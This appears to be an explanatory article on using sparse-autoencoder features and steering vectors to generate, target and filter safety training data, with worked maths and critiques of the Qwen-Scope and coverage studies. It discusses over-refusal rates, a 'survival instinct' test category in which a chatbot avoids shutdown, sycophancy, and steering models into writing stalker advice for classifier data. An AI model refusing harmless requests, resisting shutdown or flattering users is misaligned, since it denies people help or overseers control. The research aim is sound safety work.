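# Using a model's internal features to make and filter safety training data: methods, results and hidden artifacts

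## What does it mean to use a model's internals to make safety data?

Safety training data are examples used to teach a language model which requests to refuse and which to answer, or to teach a classifier (a separate model that sorts texts into classes) to recognise bad outputs. People write some of these examples, and language models write many of the others. Since about 2025, several research groups have also guided this work with the numbers that a model computes internally while it reads or writes. They use those numbers to find out which examples a dataset lacks, to push a model into writing text it would otherwise avoid, or to choose examples to remove.

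Researchers are interested in using a model's internals partly because safety datasets contain few rare harmful requests. These datasets usually start from a hand-written list of broad categories, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm, and training on them improves refusal mainly for the cases they cover. The Qwen Team suggests in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) that a model has often already learned an internal representation of an unusual harm from general text, and lacks only the examples that would link it to a refusal. If so, a few targeted examples could improve refusal as much as a much larger number of random ones.

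Bad outputs are also scarce, because better safety training makes models produce fewer toxic, false or flattering answers. This leaves less material for training the classifiers that should catch such answers, which *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) describes as a paradox. A common workaround is to generate such answers with a less careful model. *The Safety Reminder* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, used a weakly aligned model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, to answer 100 jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals) from each category of an existing collection. A guard model, which is a classifier for unsafe text, then discarded the answers that weren't harmful. The remaining 227 examples all came from one small model, whose style may differ from that of the models a classifier will later monitor.

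### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Qwen3-8B, which appears repeatedly in this literature, has 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a recognisable pattern, such as talk of burglary. Barez and colleagues allow that features may have more complicated shapes, and they warn that a direction can change a model's behaviour without capturing everything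 the model represents about the concept. Methods for making data still mostly use directions, because they are easy to measure and to add to the model's activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions without anyone naming them beforehand. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

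z = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset, σ is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training makes the squared distance between x and x̂ small while keeping z sparse, meaning only a few features are active at once. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the sum of the entries of z to make it sparse. The Qwen Team keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Its SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 features and a k of 50 or 100.

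In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset and k = 1, and the activation is (3, 4). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets 3, 4 and 5. It keeps only the largest, so the sparse code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so a single feature reconstructs the activation exactly. Real reconstructions are only approximate, and a method that reads only the code misses whatever they leave out.

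This process gives the features numbers but no labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those passages have in common. In Li and colleagues' work, feature 2039 responded to questions about which bank to rob and which houses to burgle, and GPT-4o mini summarised it as robbery and burglary. Feature 46477 responded to the word "According" and was unrelated to safety.

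### Steering vectors

A feature can be read, and it can also be written. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, in order to push the text towards a trait. The simplest recipe, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises, takes one pair of contrasting prompts, records the activation for each at some layer, and subtracts. A single pair also differs in topic, wording and length, however, and all of that ends up in the difference. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of varied pairs to reduce this noise. With N pairs, where xᵢ⁺ shows the trait and xᵢ⁻ its opposite, the steering vector is

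v = (1/N) Σ (h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)),

in which h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, usually at the last token of the text. During generation the activation h becomes

h + λv,

and the number λ is the steering strength. A positive λ pushes the text towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. The model's weights stay as they were.

Suppose two toxic texts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and their civil counterparts give (1, 1) and (3, 1). The differences are (3, 0) and (3, 2), and their mean is v = (3, 1). If the model's activation while writing is (2, 2), steering with λ = 1 moves it to (5, 3), and λ = −1 moves it to (−1, 1). With λ = 3 it moves to (11, 5), which is well outside anything the four texts produced, and the later layers have to work from that activation. Some researchers first divide v by its length, here √10 or about 3.16, so that λ alone sets how far the activation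 moves.

Some methods add the vector at a single token position, while others add it at every position after the prompt. Deshpande and colleagues mostly steer all layers at once, using vectors they estimate from 128 pairs. An SAE feature can also replace v, since it is also a direction.

### The data and the models that learn from them

This research involves three kinds of safety data. Refusal and answer examples pair a request with the response a chat model should give. If the request is harmful, the response is a refusal, perhaps with a safer suggestion; otherwise, it is ordinary help. The harmless requests matter because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything that sounds dangerous. Preference pairs contain one prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Developers use them to train a reward model, which scores responses to guide a chat model's training.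 Labelled examples for classifiers are texts labelled by whether they show a fault such as toxicity.

The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model trained on that data is the student. They may be copies of the same model or unrelated models. When a model's internal features guide the writing, that model is the guide. The Qwen Team took features from Qwen3-8B, followed a recipe in which GPT-4 writes the requests and GPT-3.5 writes most of the responses, and trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting data. Qwen3-8B was therefore both guide and student, and the teachers were other models.

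Many of the student models are trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the new weight matrix as W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where W₀ is the frozen original, r is the rank (the width of the thin matrices) and α is a scaling constant unrelated to steering. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Small research groups use LoRA because it trains so few weights. This also limits how training can change the student, so a finding from LoRA training may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

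### One request, three jobs

Developers can use a model's internals to choose what data to write, to change the model while it writes, and to decide which data to keep. A project can use any one of these methods or combine several. For example, suppose a developer's safety data contain plenty of threats and insults but no requests about secretly following a person, such as "How can I see where my ex goes after work without her noticing?"

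To choose what to write, the developer runs the existing examples through the guiding model and its SAE and lists the safety-related features that none of them activates (the share that they do activate is the dataset's feature coverage). One feature on the list is labeled "covert tracking of a person". The developer gives that label to a writing model, which produces the question about the ex. Under the Qwen Team's recipe, the writing model would also produce disguised versions, such as one that presents the question as research for a detective novel, and then a refusal to go with them. The developer uses the guiding model's internals only to choose the topic, then prompts the writing model in the ordinary way, without altering its activations.

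Suppose the developer also wants a classifier that flags answers helpful to stalkers. Training it requires examples of such answers, but a well-behaved model will refuse when asked about the ex. So the developer collects pairs of compliant and refusing answers to similar questions, computes the mean difference between their activations, and adds it, scaled by λ, to the model's activations as it writes. If λ is well chosen, the model gives the stalker advice, and the developer labels the text "unsafe". The same text could serve as the rejected response in a preference pair. Deshpande and colleagues use a similar method to produce toxic, sycophantic and factually unfaithful responses, though they don't cover stalking.

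The developer then decides which texts to keep. One of the writing model's attempts may have drifted into general advice on getting over a break-up. It mentions an ex but doesn't activate the tracking feature, so the developer drops it. Li and colleagues keep a text only if the feature's highest activation anywhere in it exceeds a fixed threshold. The same approach works on data that other people have written. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scores preference pairs, giving a higher score when the chosen response activates safe features more strongly, and unsafe features less strongly, than the rejected response does. If a careless annotator had marked the stalking advice as the chosen response, that pair should rank near the bottom, among the pairs the method discards.

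### What prompting and text filters do instead

Most synthetic safety data are made without using a model's internals. A developer writes an instruction, a model follows it, and a second model reads the result and accepts or rejects it. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Safety for Whom?* to teach a model to refuse political manipulation. They put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, let the model respond, and have the guard model WildGuard check that the response is a refusal. They call the instruction "steering", but it affects the model's activations only through the text of the prompt.

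Prompting works on any model that accepts text, whereas reading or changing activations requires access to the model's inner computations. But prompting can leave out whole kinds of examples. A model asked for a hundred harassing requests may well write a hundred threats, and a guard model will pass them all as on topic, because neither model tracks which kinds of harassment are missing. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the standard procedure also drops a prompt without comment when it fails to draw out an acceptable refusal, and the dropped prompts may be the hardest. The guard model is also limited to its own categories. LlamaGuard 3's elections category covers false statements about electoral systems but not targeted persuasion, so a filter built on it could not enforce the boundary these researchers wanted.

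The feature-based methods also rely on models that read text, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. Language models write the feature labels and judge which features matter for safety. If the tracking feature had been labeled "questions about commuting", the developer would never have asked for the stalking request. The internal check at the end would not have caught the error, because it only confirms that a text activates a feature someone has already selected.

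### Artifacts

An artifact is a property of the data that comes from how it was made and that its makers did not intend to teach. Text-only methods also produce artifacts. For example, a student model may learn the phrasing of one refusal template instead of the reason for refusing. When a model's internals guide how the data is made, artifacts can take four forms.

A blind spot is a kind of unsafe content that the guiding features do not represent or respond to. The dictionary might have a feature for following someone on foot but none for misusing a family's location-sharing app. A suitable feature can also exist but fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction, a fault that Barez and colleagues list as feature absorption. In either case, the developer doesn't see that examples are missing. A filter that relies on the same features would even discard a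 good example about the app if one turned up by chance.

Narrow range means the examples cover the right subject but vary too little. Keeping only the texts with the highest feature activations favours the most blatant wording, so the student may be trained on many messages from openly menacing stalkers and none from stalkers who claim to be worried about a partner's safety. Steering can also narrow the range because it pushes every text in the same direction.

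Steering may slightly shift a model's word choices throughout a text, leaving traces that no reader would notice but a student model could still pick up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a precedent, subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes on a trait through unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. This concern applies most directly to changing the model while it writes. Choosing topics and filtering texts don't alter the model's activations, although a filter can still shift the statistics of the texts it keeps.

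When the trained student becomes the guide or teacher for another round, a subject that the first round missed is also missing from the new model's training. Features also drift as a model trains, and Barez and colleagues note that an SAE fitted to one stage of training works less well on another. A developer who keeps the old SAE may therefore measure the new model's features less accurately, while one who trains a new SAE takes its features from a model that the first round's data have already shaped.

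## How can internal features show what a dataset lacks?

Finding the kinds of harm that a safety dataset doesn't cover requires a list of what it should contain. Li and colleagues take that list from a language model's internal features. They run a large collection of relevant text, called the anchor set, through the model and note which features activate. They then look for the features that no example in the existing training data, called the seed set, activates. These missing features correspond to gaps that the developer wants to fill.

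### Measuring coverage

For a text x, the SAE gives a list of feature strengths at each token. A feature may respond strongly to one word and not at all to the rest, so Li and colleagues take its highest strength anywhere in the text, written gᵢ(x) for feature i. They skip the fixed tokens that open every chat prompt. The feature counts as active if gᵢ(x) is greater than a threshold δ.

Let F be the set of features that bear on the task, such as those for criminal requests when the task is to detect toxicity. F_anchor contains the members of F that at least one anchor text activates, and F_data contains those that at least one text in the dataset activates. Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), or feature coverage for short, is

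FAC = |F_data| / |F_anchor|,

where the bars stand for the number of features in a set. The missing features are those in F_anchor but not in F_data.

Suppose the anchor set activates four relevant features and the seed set activates two of them. The numbers below are each feature's highest activation strength across the texts in each set.

| Feature | Anchor set | Seed set | One new example |
|---|---|---|---|
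| Burglary | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Threats | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Buying drugs | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating in exams | 1.9 | 0 | 1.2 |

With δ = 0, the seed set covers burglary and threats, so its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. Adding the new example about exams raises coverage to 3/4 = 0.75, with drug buying still missing. With δ = 1.5, the new example activates the exam feature too weakly to count, so coverage stays at 0.5. With δ = 2, the anchor set no longer activates the exam feature either, so the denominator falls to three and coverage becomes 2/3 with the same data. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold and anchor set.

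The formula can also give a score of 1 to a dataset that still has gaps, if the dataset activates some relevant features outside the anchor set. The list of missing features is therefore a safer guide than the fraction.

### From a missing feature to a new example

Li and colleagues trained their SAE on about 711,000 user queries, using activations from the middle layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The SAE has 65,536 features and keeps the 20 strongest at each token. Their default activation threshold is zero, so in practice a feature counts as covered once it is among the 20 strongest at a single token of a single text.

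The next step is to decide which features matter for the task. GPT-4o mini labels each feature based on the ten short passages that activate it most, or answers "Cannot Tell". In a separate conversation, it checks the label against the passages. It then compares the feature with a written guideline and rates its relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and only a "No" excludes the feature. Under the toxicity guideline, a feature for buying and selling heroin and methamphetamine passed, and one for calendar dates did not.

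Some of these judgments are lenient. The guideline for "survival instinct" describes a chatbot that wants to avoid being shut down, but GPT-4o mini accepted a feature that responds to users' insults, such as "How incompetent are you?" In the example written for that feature, the user is rude but doesn't threaten to switch the chatbot off, although one of the two possible answers accuses the user of "trying to shut me down" over a disagreement. A wrong "Yes" at this stage adds a feature to the list of gaps, and the later steps then target a gap that has little to do with the task.

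For toxicity detection, the anchor set was 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which people either asked a chatbot for help or tried to provoke harmful answers. Li and colleagues compared this set with a first batch of synthetic data generated from the seed examples and found 214 features missing from the batch.

The procedure then generates examples for each missing feature in two steps. In the first, a generator model receives the feature's description and writes a few candidates. The SAE scores them, and the procedure keeps the one that activates the feature most and the one that activates it least. The generator wrote both from the same description, so the weak example is not a harmless counterpart to the strong one. In the second step, the generator receives both examples as demonstrations and writes a new set of candidates. The procedure discards any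 whose activation is not above δ and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest. For a feature about cheating in exams, one query it kept asked how people cheat without getting into trouble, framed as a request for help with a story.

The pair of demonstrations helps moderately. Prompting with the description alone produced data that activated 149 of the 214 missing features, and the two-step version, which includes the demonstrations, activated 175. At a threshold of 4, the counts fell to 20 and 39. Both versions therefore activated most of the missing features, but few of them strongly.

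### Why coverage might reduce error

The case for coverage rests partly on a theorem. Let D be the distribution of texts that the trained model π will meet, D_gen the distribution from which the synthesis procedure draws, and S_gen the finite set of examples it produces. R_D(π) is the model's expected loss on D, and R̂_S(π) is its average loss on the synthetic examples. Li and colleagues define the generalisation error as the absolute difference between these two and show that

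Err(π) ≤ 2C · TV(D, D_gen) + |R_Dgen(π) − R̂_S(π)|.

C is the largest possible loss, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The first term is the distribution gap, which is large when synthetic texts are unlike real ones. The second is the sampling error, which arises because the dataset is finite. The theorem bounds only the difference between the two losses, so a model that does equally badly on real and synthetic texts still has a small error by this measure.

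Suppose half of real harmful requests are threats and half are fraud, while the synthetic data are 80 per cent threats and 20 per cent fraud. If the texts are otherwise alike, the total variation distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. With a loss between 0 and 1, the distribution gap contributes at most 0.6.

Nobody can compute this distance for real text, so Li and colleagues move the comparison into feature space. Using Pinsker's inequality and the chain rule for KL divergence, they obtain

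TV(D, D_gen) ≤ √(½[KL(P_Z ‖ Q_Z) + ε_cond]).

P_Z and Q_Z are the distributions of feature strengths in real and synthetic text. KL divergence measures how far apart they are. It is zero when they match and infinite when feature strengths that occur in real text have zero probability in synthetic text. The residual ε_cond measures how much real and synthetic texts differ when their feature strengths are the same. It can be large even if the two distributions match, because many different texts produce the same strengths. Filling in missing features does not directly reduce ε_cond, though including real passages that activate the feature in the generator's prompt is meant to limit it.

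The divergence between feature strengths is also too hard to minimise directly, so the last step simplifies it by giving equal probability to every relevant feature that ever fires in the anchor set, and doing the same separately for the synthetic data. The simplified divergence is infinite if the synthetic data lacks any of the anchor set's active features, and zero when the two sets of active features are identical.

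This step discards how often each feature fires, how strongly, and which features fire together. Suppose there are two features, theft and drugs, and each text activates exactly one. If 90 per cent of real requests are about theft and 90 per cent of synthetic ones are about drugs, coverage is 1 and the simplified divergence is zero. But the total variation distance is at least 0.8, so with a loss between 0 and 1, the first term of the bound is at least 1.6. That is larger than any possible error, so the theorem places no useful limit on the error for this dataset, even though coverage is complete. Full coverage can also hide missing combinations of features. A dataset might cover drug dealing and school pupils in separate texts but contain no requests about selling drugs to pupils. Li and colleagues don't derive an inequality that bounds the true divergence using the simplified one. The theorem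 gives a reason to expect that coverage matters, but it doesn't guarantee that raising coverage lowers the error.

*Matched Data, Better Models* (Das et al., 2026) keeps more of the distribution by selecting a subset of existing training data whose SAE features closely match the distribution in a target set. On DataComp-medium, a benchmark for filtering pairs of images and captions, this method had the best accuracy among those that use no external model, both on the image-recognition test ImageNet-1K and on average over 38 tasks. This suggests that matching feature frequencies is practical, although the method doesn't write new data and nobody has shown that the result carries over to safety examples.

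For the sampling error, Li and colleagues derive a second bound:

expected sampling error ≤ √(2σ²H/n) + cH/n.

Here n is the number of examples, σ² and c describe how the loss varies, and H is the entropy of the synthetic dataset, a measure of how unpredictable its texts are. The paper uses this bound to justify the two demonstrations, which lower H by restricting what the generator is likely to write. But a generator that always wrote the same sentence would have zero entropy, so lowering entropy can conflict with raising coverage, which favours varied data. The two bounds do not show how to balance these aims. The first bound also requires a loss that never exceeds C, yet the paper introduces the second by observing that language models' training losses often break such limits. Both bounds treat the examples as independent draws, whereas the procedure keeps only the highest-ranked candidates.

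### Results on four tasks

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Li and colleagues tested the method on toxicity detection, reward modelling, behaviour steering and instruction following. They compared it with rival methods, using the same number of synthetic examples and the same training procedure for each.

The toxicity classifier was based on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with 200 synthetic examples and tested on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user queries of which 7.33 per cent are toxic. The measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each query a score, and the developer flags everything above some cutoff. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic queries that are flagged. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a particular cutoff. If a classifier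 ranks five queries and the two toxic ones come first and third, precision is 1 when it has found the first and 2/3 when it has found the second, for an average of about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on ToxicChat.

The headline result is a rise from 38.97 to 62.60 per cent. The best rival dataset reached 58.83 per cent, and the spreads overlap, so the lead over that rival is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the result for the same base model is 49.12 per cent. According to the training appendix, the headline figure comes from LoRA training, which changes the model's internal layers as well as the classifier on top, while the lower figure comes from head-only training, which changes only the classifier. Li and colleagues use head-only training for most of their further toxicity experiments because it tests more directly whether the data help to separate toxic from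 harmless queries.

| Task and training | Baseline | Best rival | Coverage-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, LoRA (AUPRC, %) | 38.97 | 58.83 | 62.60 |
| Toxicity, head only (AUPRC, %) | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 45.43 ± 0.88 | 49.12 ± 0.49 |
| Reward model, LoRA (accuracy, %) | 62.90 ± 1.93 | 72.75 ± 2.19 | 76.22 ± 1.03 |
| Reward model, head only (accuracy, %) | 62.90 ± 1.93 | 71.91 ± 0.26 | 74.76 ± 0.23 |

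The baselines are the same under LoRA and head-only training. For reward modelling, the score for the full human-annotated dataset also matches to two decimal places, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different training methods. Both sets of results probably use the same baseline figures. If so, part of the 23.63-point rise in toxicity detection comes from switching to LoRA and not from the data. Comparisons with competing approaches avoid this problem, and they show a lead of 3.77 points with LoRA and 3.69 with head-only training. The head-only lead is clearer because the spreads don't overlap.

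Even that lead may be due partly to a better match with ToxicChat's style, not to coverage alone. The prompt that Li and colleagues gave their generator asked for short, casual queries with slang, hesitations and small grammatical mistakes. ToxicChat consists of real users' queries, which often look like that. Most of the rival data came from the other methods' published code, which used its own prompts.

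The reward model had to judge which of two responses people would prefer. Li and colleagues drew an anchor set of 4,000 examples from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, found 312 missing features, and kept 300 synthetic preference pairs. They measured how often the model scored the preferred response higher on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. With LoRA training, average accuracy rose by about 13 points. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 51.89 ± 8.96, little better than guessing, to 75.63 ± 1.18, compared with 70.34 ± 2.77 for the best competing method. Accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 67.68 to 62.60 ± 3.28. It did not fall with head-only training, which scored 72.46 ± 0.78 on reasoning.

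The behaviour-steering test was much smaller and covered only sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with the user, and survival instinct. Li and colleagues found five missing features for the first and seven for the second, and kept three examples. They computed steering vectors from contrasting answers and added them at layer 12 with multipliers between −1 and 1. (The paper also describes fine-tuning the model on the synthetic data for this task, but its training appendix sets out only the steering vector.) Each test question offered two answers, and the model got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders. This matters because the model's tendency to prefer option A, whatever it contained, inflated ordinary accuracy. With the coverage-guided data, scores kept improving as the multiplier rose, while scores for most competing methods improved at first and then got worse.

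With so few examples, each one matters, and they are easy to misread. In one, an art historian who believes that art requires human intention asks whether AI-generated images deserve equal status. "Disagree" is the flattering answer and is correctly labeled as such, but the explanation printed beside it praises that answer for being independent of the user's view.

For instruction following, Li and colleagues used the method to find 2,004 missing features, and trained Meta-Llama-3-8B on 2,000 synthetic examples. They tested the model on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4-Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. It won about as often as a model trained on 300,000 examples from Magpie, a method in which a chat model invents user requests from an empty prompt. The Magpie figures come from the Magpie paper. The main result uses one training run, though three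 runs with different random seeds gave very similar scores. In their summary for ICML 2026, Li and colleagues say this suggests that careful targeting can help more than a larger dataset. The result is about general helpfulness, and the reduction in data may be different for refusals.

### Is coverage what improves the model?

Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between a dataset's coverage and the AUPRC of the toxicity classifier trained on it. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the datasets, is 0.90. Generic measures of variety in wording, syntax or meaning correlated much less strongly with performance.

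Each point in such a correlation is a whole dataset. The toxicity comparison has eight synthetic datasets and two human-annotated baselines, so its correlation uses at most ten points. With ten points, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which widens to 0.74 to 0.99 with eight. A real association is likely, but its strength is uncertain. One point is the team's own dataset, which they built for high coverage and which scored best. It would raise the correlation even if something else about that dataset, such as its casual style, had produced the score.

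A separate experiment gives better evidence because it varies coverage directly. Li and colleagues wrote examples for about 30, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the missing features, which came to 61, 124, 185 and 200 features. In one version they wrote one example per feature, so the dataset grew with coverage. In the other they always used 200 examples. AUPRC rose with coverage in both versions, and at the same coverage, using 200 examples instead of one per feature added little. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 1,000 for the same features raised AUPRC only from 49.12 ± 0.49 to 49.91 ± 0.53.

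The version with a fixed 200 examples supports a causal interpretation because the generator, prompt and dataset size all stayed the same. But the effect is limited. All the plotted scores lie between 44 and 50 per cent, so the first 61 features had already produced about half of the rise from the baseline of 38.97 to 49.12.

The experiment shows that 200 examples spread over many features work better than 200 concentrated on a few. That could be true of any sensible list of topics, since when 61 features share 200 examples, each gets about three, and those three are likely to resemble one another. A better test of the SAE's contribution would have a language model list 200 harmful topics without an SAE, then spread the same number of examples over them using the same writing prompt. In the paper's closest comparison, Li and colleagues replaced SAE features with clusters of text embeddings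 (vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together), and they report that the SAE features guided the writing better.

AUPRC can also change when the number of missing features targeted stays nearly the same. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 increased that number only from 108 to 112, but AUPRC rose from 44.20 to 45.98. Li and colleagues attribute this to the stricter filter, which removes texts that express a feature weakly. Counting features as present or missing doesn't measure how strongly a text expresses them.

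The choice of generator mattered more. Under the default settings, data written by LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.12 ± 0.49, while data written by GPT-4o mini scored 44.90 ± 0.57, slightly below the best rival's 45.43 ± 0.88. The features that guided the writing also came from Llama, and Llama was the model trained on the resulting data, though the same data also improved classifiers built on Mistral and Qwen models. The default threshold and sampling temperature were the best of those tried, and Li and colleagues scored these trials on the same benchmark as the main result. At two of the five other thresholds, where there were roughly 60 to 110 missing features to write for, the coverage-guided data scored below the best rival.

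## Does filling the missing features make a chat model safer?

Li and colleagues tested coverage-guided data on classifiers, reward models, steering vectors and general instruction following, but did not test whether a chat model refuses the right requests. The Qwen Team did so in *Qwen-Scope*. They used missing features to write 4,000 safety examples and trained a chat model on these and other data. They then measured the model's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it answers) and over-refusal (the share of harmless requests it refuses). Developers need both measures because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

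### From a missing feature to a training example

To choose target features, the Qwen Team first had a judge model read each feature's label and rate the feature's relevance to safety training from 0 to 1. Features that scored at least a threshold τ were eligible. The team then ran a seed set through the guiding model and gave priority to eligible features that no seed example activated.

Suppose τ is 0.7. A feature for covert tracking scores 0.9 and no seed example activates it, so it goes to the top of the list. A feature for forged prescriptions scores 0.8, but two seed examples activate it, so the developer writes examples for it only if the budget allows. A feature for calendar dates scores 0.1, so it is excluded no matter how rare it is in the seed set.

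For each target, a writing model turns the label into a plain prompt, then writes adversarial versions of that prompt that disguise the same intent. The risk category of the feature and the prompt determines whether the response is a refusal or ordinary help, so some of the new examples teach the chat model to answer.

Finally, the procedure runs each prompt through the guiding model and keeps it only if the target feature fires. The judge's relevance score doesn't affect this decision. The check applies only to the prompt, so it can't catch a poor response.

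The SAE had about 65,000 features and took its input from layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, which was both the source of the features and the model being fine-tuned. The seed set came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 prompts and responses that includes harmful and harmless requests in both plain and adversarial forms. Language models wrote most of these examples, though the Qwen Team calls them real, and the team generated its new data in nearly the same way. It trained every version of the fine-tuned model with LoRA on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and balanced the safety data between harmful and harmless examples.

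The synthetic examples activated 99.74 per cent of the target features. Untargeted synthetic data of the same size missed a substantial share of them, as did examples drawn at random from WildJailbreak. The high score is unsurprising because the procedure discards every prompt that doesn't activate its target, but it does show that the writing model could produce a prompt for almost any target from a short label. The Qwen Team describes coverage as a proxy that doesn't guarantee better behaviour, so it went on to train the student.

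### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

All the versions in the table below trained on the same general data, and they differ in the safety data added to it.

| Safety data | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
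| 4,000 real + 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered:

accuracy = ½[(100 − attack success) + (100 − over-refusal)].

This gives ½(76.0 + 79.5) = 77.75 for the feature-targeted data and ½(80.0 + 64.0) = 72.00 for the untargeted data, a difference of 5.75 points. With the feature-targeted data, over-refusal was 15.5 points lower, which adds 7.75 points to accuracy, and attack success was 4 points higher, which subtracts 2. The whole gain therefore comes from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model trained on feature-targeted data answered more of the harmful ones. The comparison with 8,000 real examples is similar, with over-refusal 14 points lower and attack success 2 points higher.

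Without safety training, the model answered 73 per cent of harmful requests. Training on any of the safety datasets reduced that to between 16.5 and 24 per cent. Targeting the examples at missing features did not reduce it further.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

The Qwen Team gives neither the number of test prompts nor the number of training runs, and its table has no error bars. There were probably 200 prompts of each kind, since all 14 attack-success and over-refusal rates are multiples of 0.5. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a study of how to select safety data, also tests on 200 harmful WildJailbreak prompts.

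The four-point difference in attack success is 48 answers against 40, out of 200 harmful prompts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The data don't show whether feature targeting made the model more or less willing to answer harmful requests.

The fall in over-refusal is harder to attribute to the choice of test prompts. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 72 to 41, and the interval for the fall is about 7 to 24 points. The interval for the change in accuracy, which combines both rates, is roughly −0.2 to 11.7 points and just includes zero.

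These intervals treat the two sets of results as independent, although both models presumably answered the same prompts. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but even then the difference in attack success would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the two models gave different results on at most 12 of the 200 harmful prompts.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Over-refusal rose from 34.5 to 43.0 per cent when the number of real examples increased from 8,000 to 40,000, then fell by half, or 21.5 points, at 120,000. Either the effect of adding data reverses, or separate runs can differ by a lot. The drop at 120,000 is larger than the 15.5-point difference between targeted and untargeted data. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of that difference the targeting produced.

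The most striking claim for the method is based on the same rows. Alibaba Cloud claimed a roughly 15-fold improvement in data efficiency when it announced the toolkit. That figure matches the ratio of 120,000 real examples to 8,000 targeted ones, which gave accuracies one point apart. But accuracy doesn't rise steadily as real data is added, so we can't reliably estimate from these results how many real examples the targeted ones replace.

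### A sharper boundary, or fewer refusals?

The Qwen Team considers lower over-refusal important. It argues that safety training should teach a model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones instead of suppressing whole subjects. For example, someone who asks how to find a tracking device hidden in her car needs an answer, but a model that has learned to refuse anything about covert tracking won't give her one.

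A model can also lower its over-refusal simply by refusing less of everything, without getting any better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these possibilities. Its measure d′ is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model merely becomes more or less inclined to refuse, d′ stays the same, provided that its inclination to refuse follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of request.

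d′ is 1.20 for the model without safety data, and between 1.15 and 1.20 for the models trained on 8,000 real examples, 40,000 real examples and the untargeted mixture. On these assumptions, those datasets made the model refuse more without helping it tell the two kinds of prompt apart. d′ rises to 1.53 with feature-targeted data and to about 1.6 with 120,000 or 200,000 real examples. This supports the Qwen Team's reading better than accuracy does, because accuracy also rises with the untargeted data, from 61.75 to 72.00. But with only 200 prompts of each kind, the improvement from 1.20 to 1.53 is uncertain. Its interval is about −0.05 to 0.71, which again leaves out variation between training runs.

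The model trained on feature-targeted data kept its general abilities. It scored higher than the model trained on untargeted data on instruction following (53.23 against 48.98 on IFEval), school mathematics (77.03 against 74.45 on GSM8K), truthfulness and general knowledge, but slightly lower on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Its mathematics score was still two points below that of the model with no safety training, and 5.5 points below that of the model trained on 120,000 real examples.

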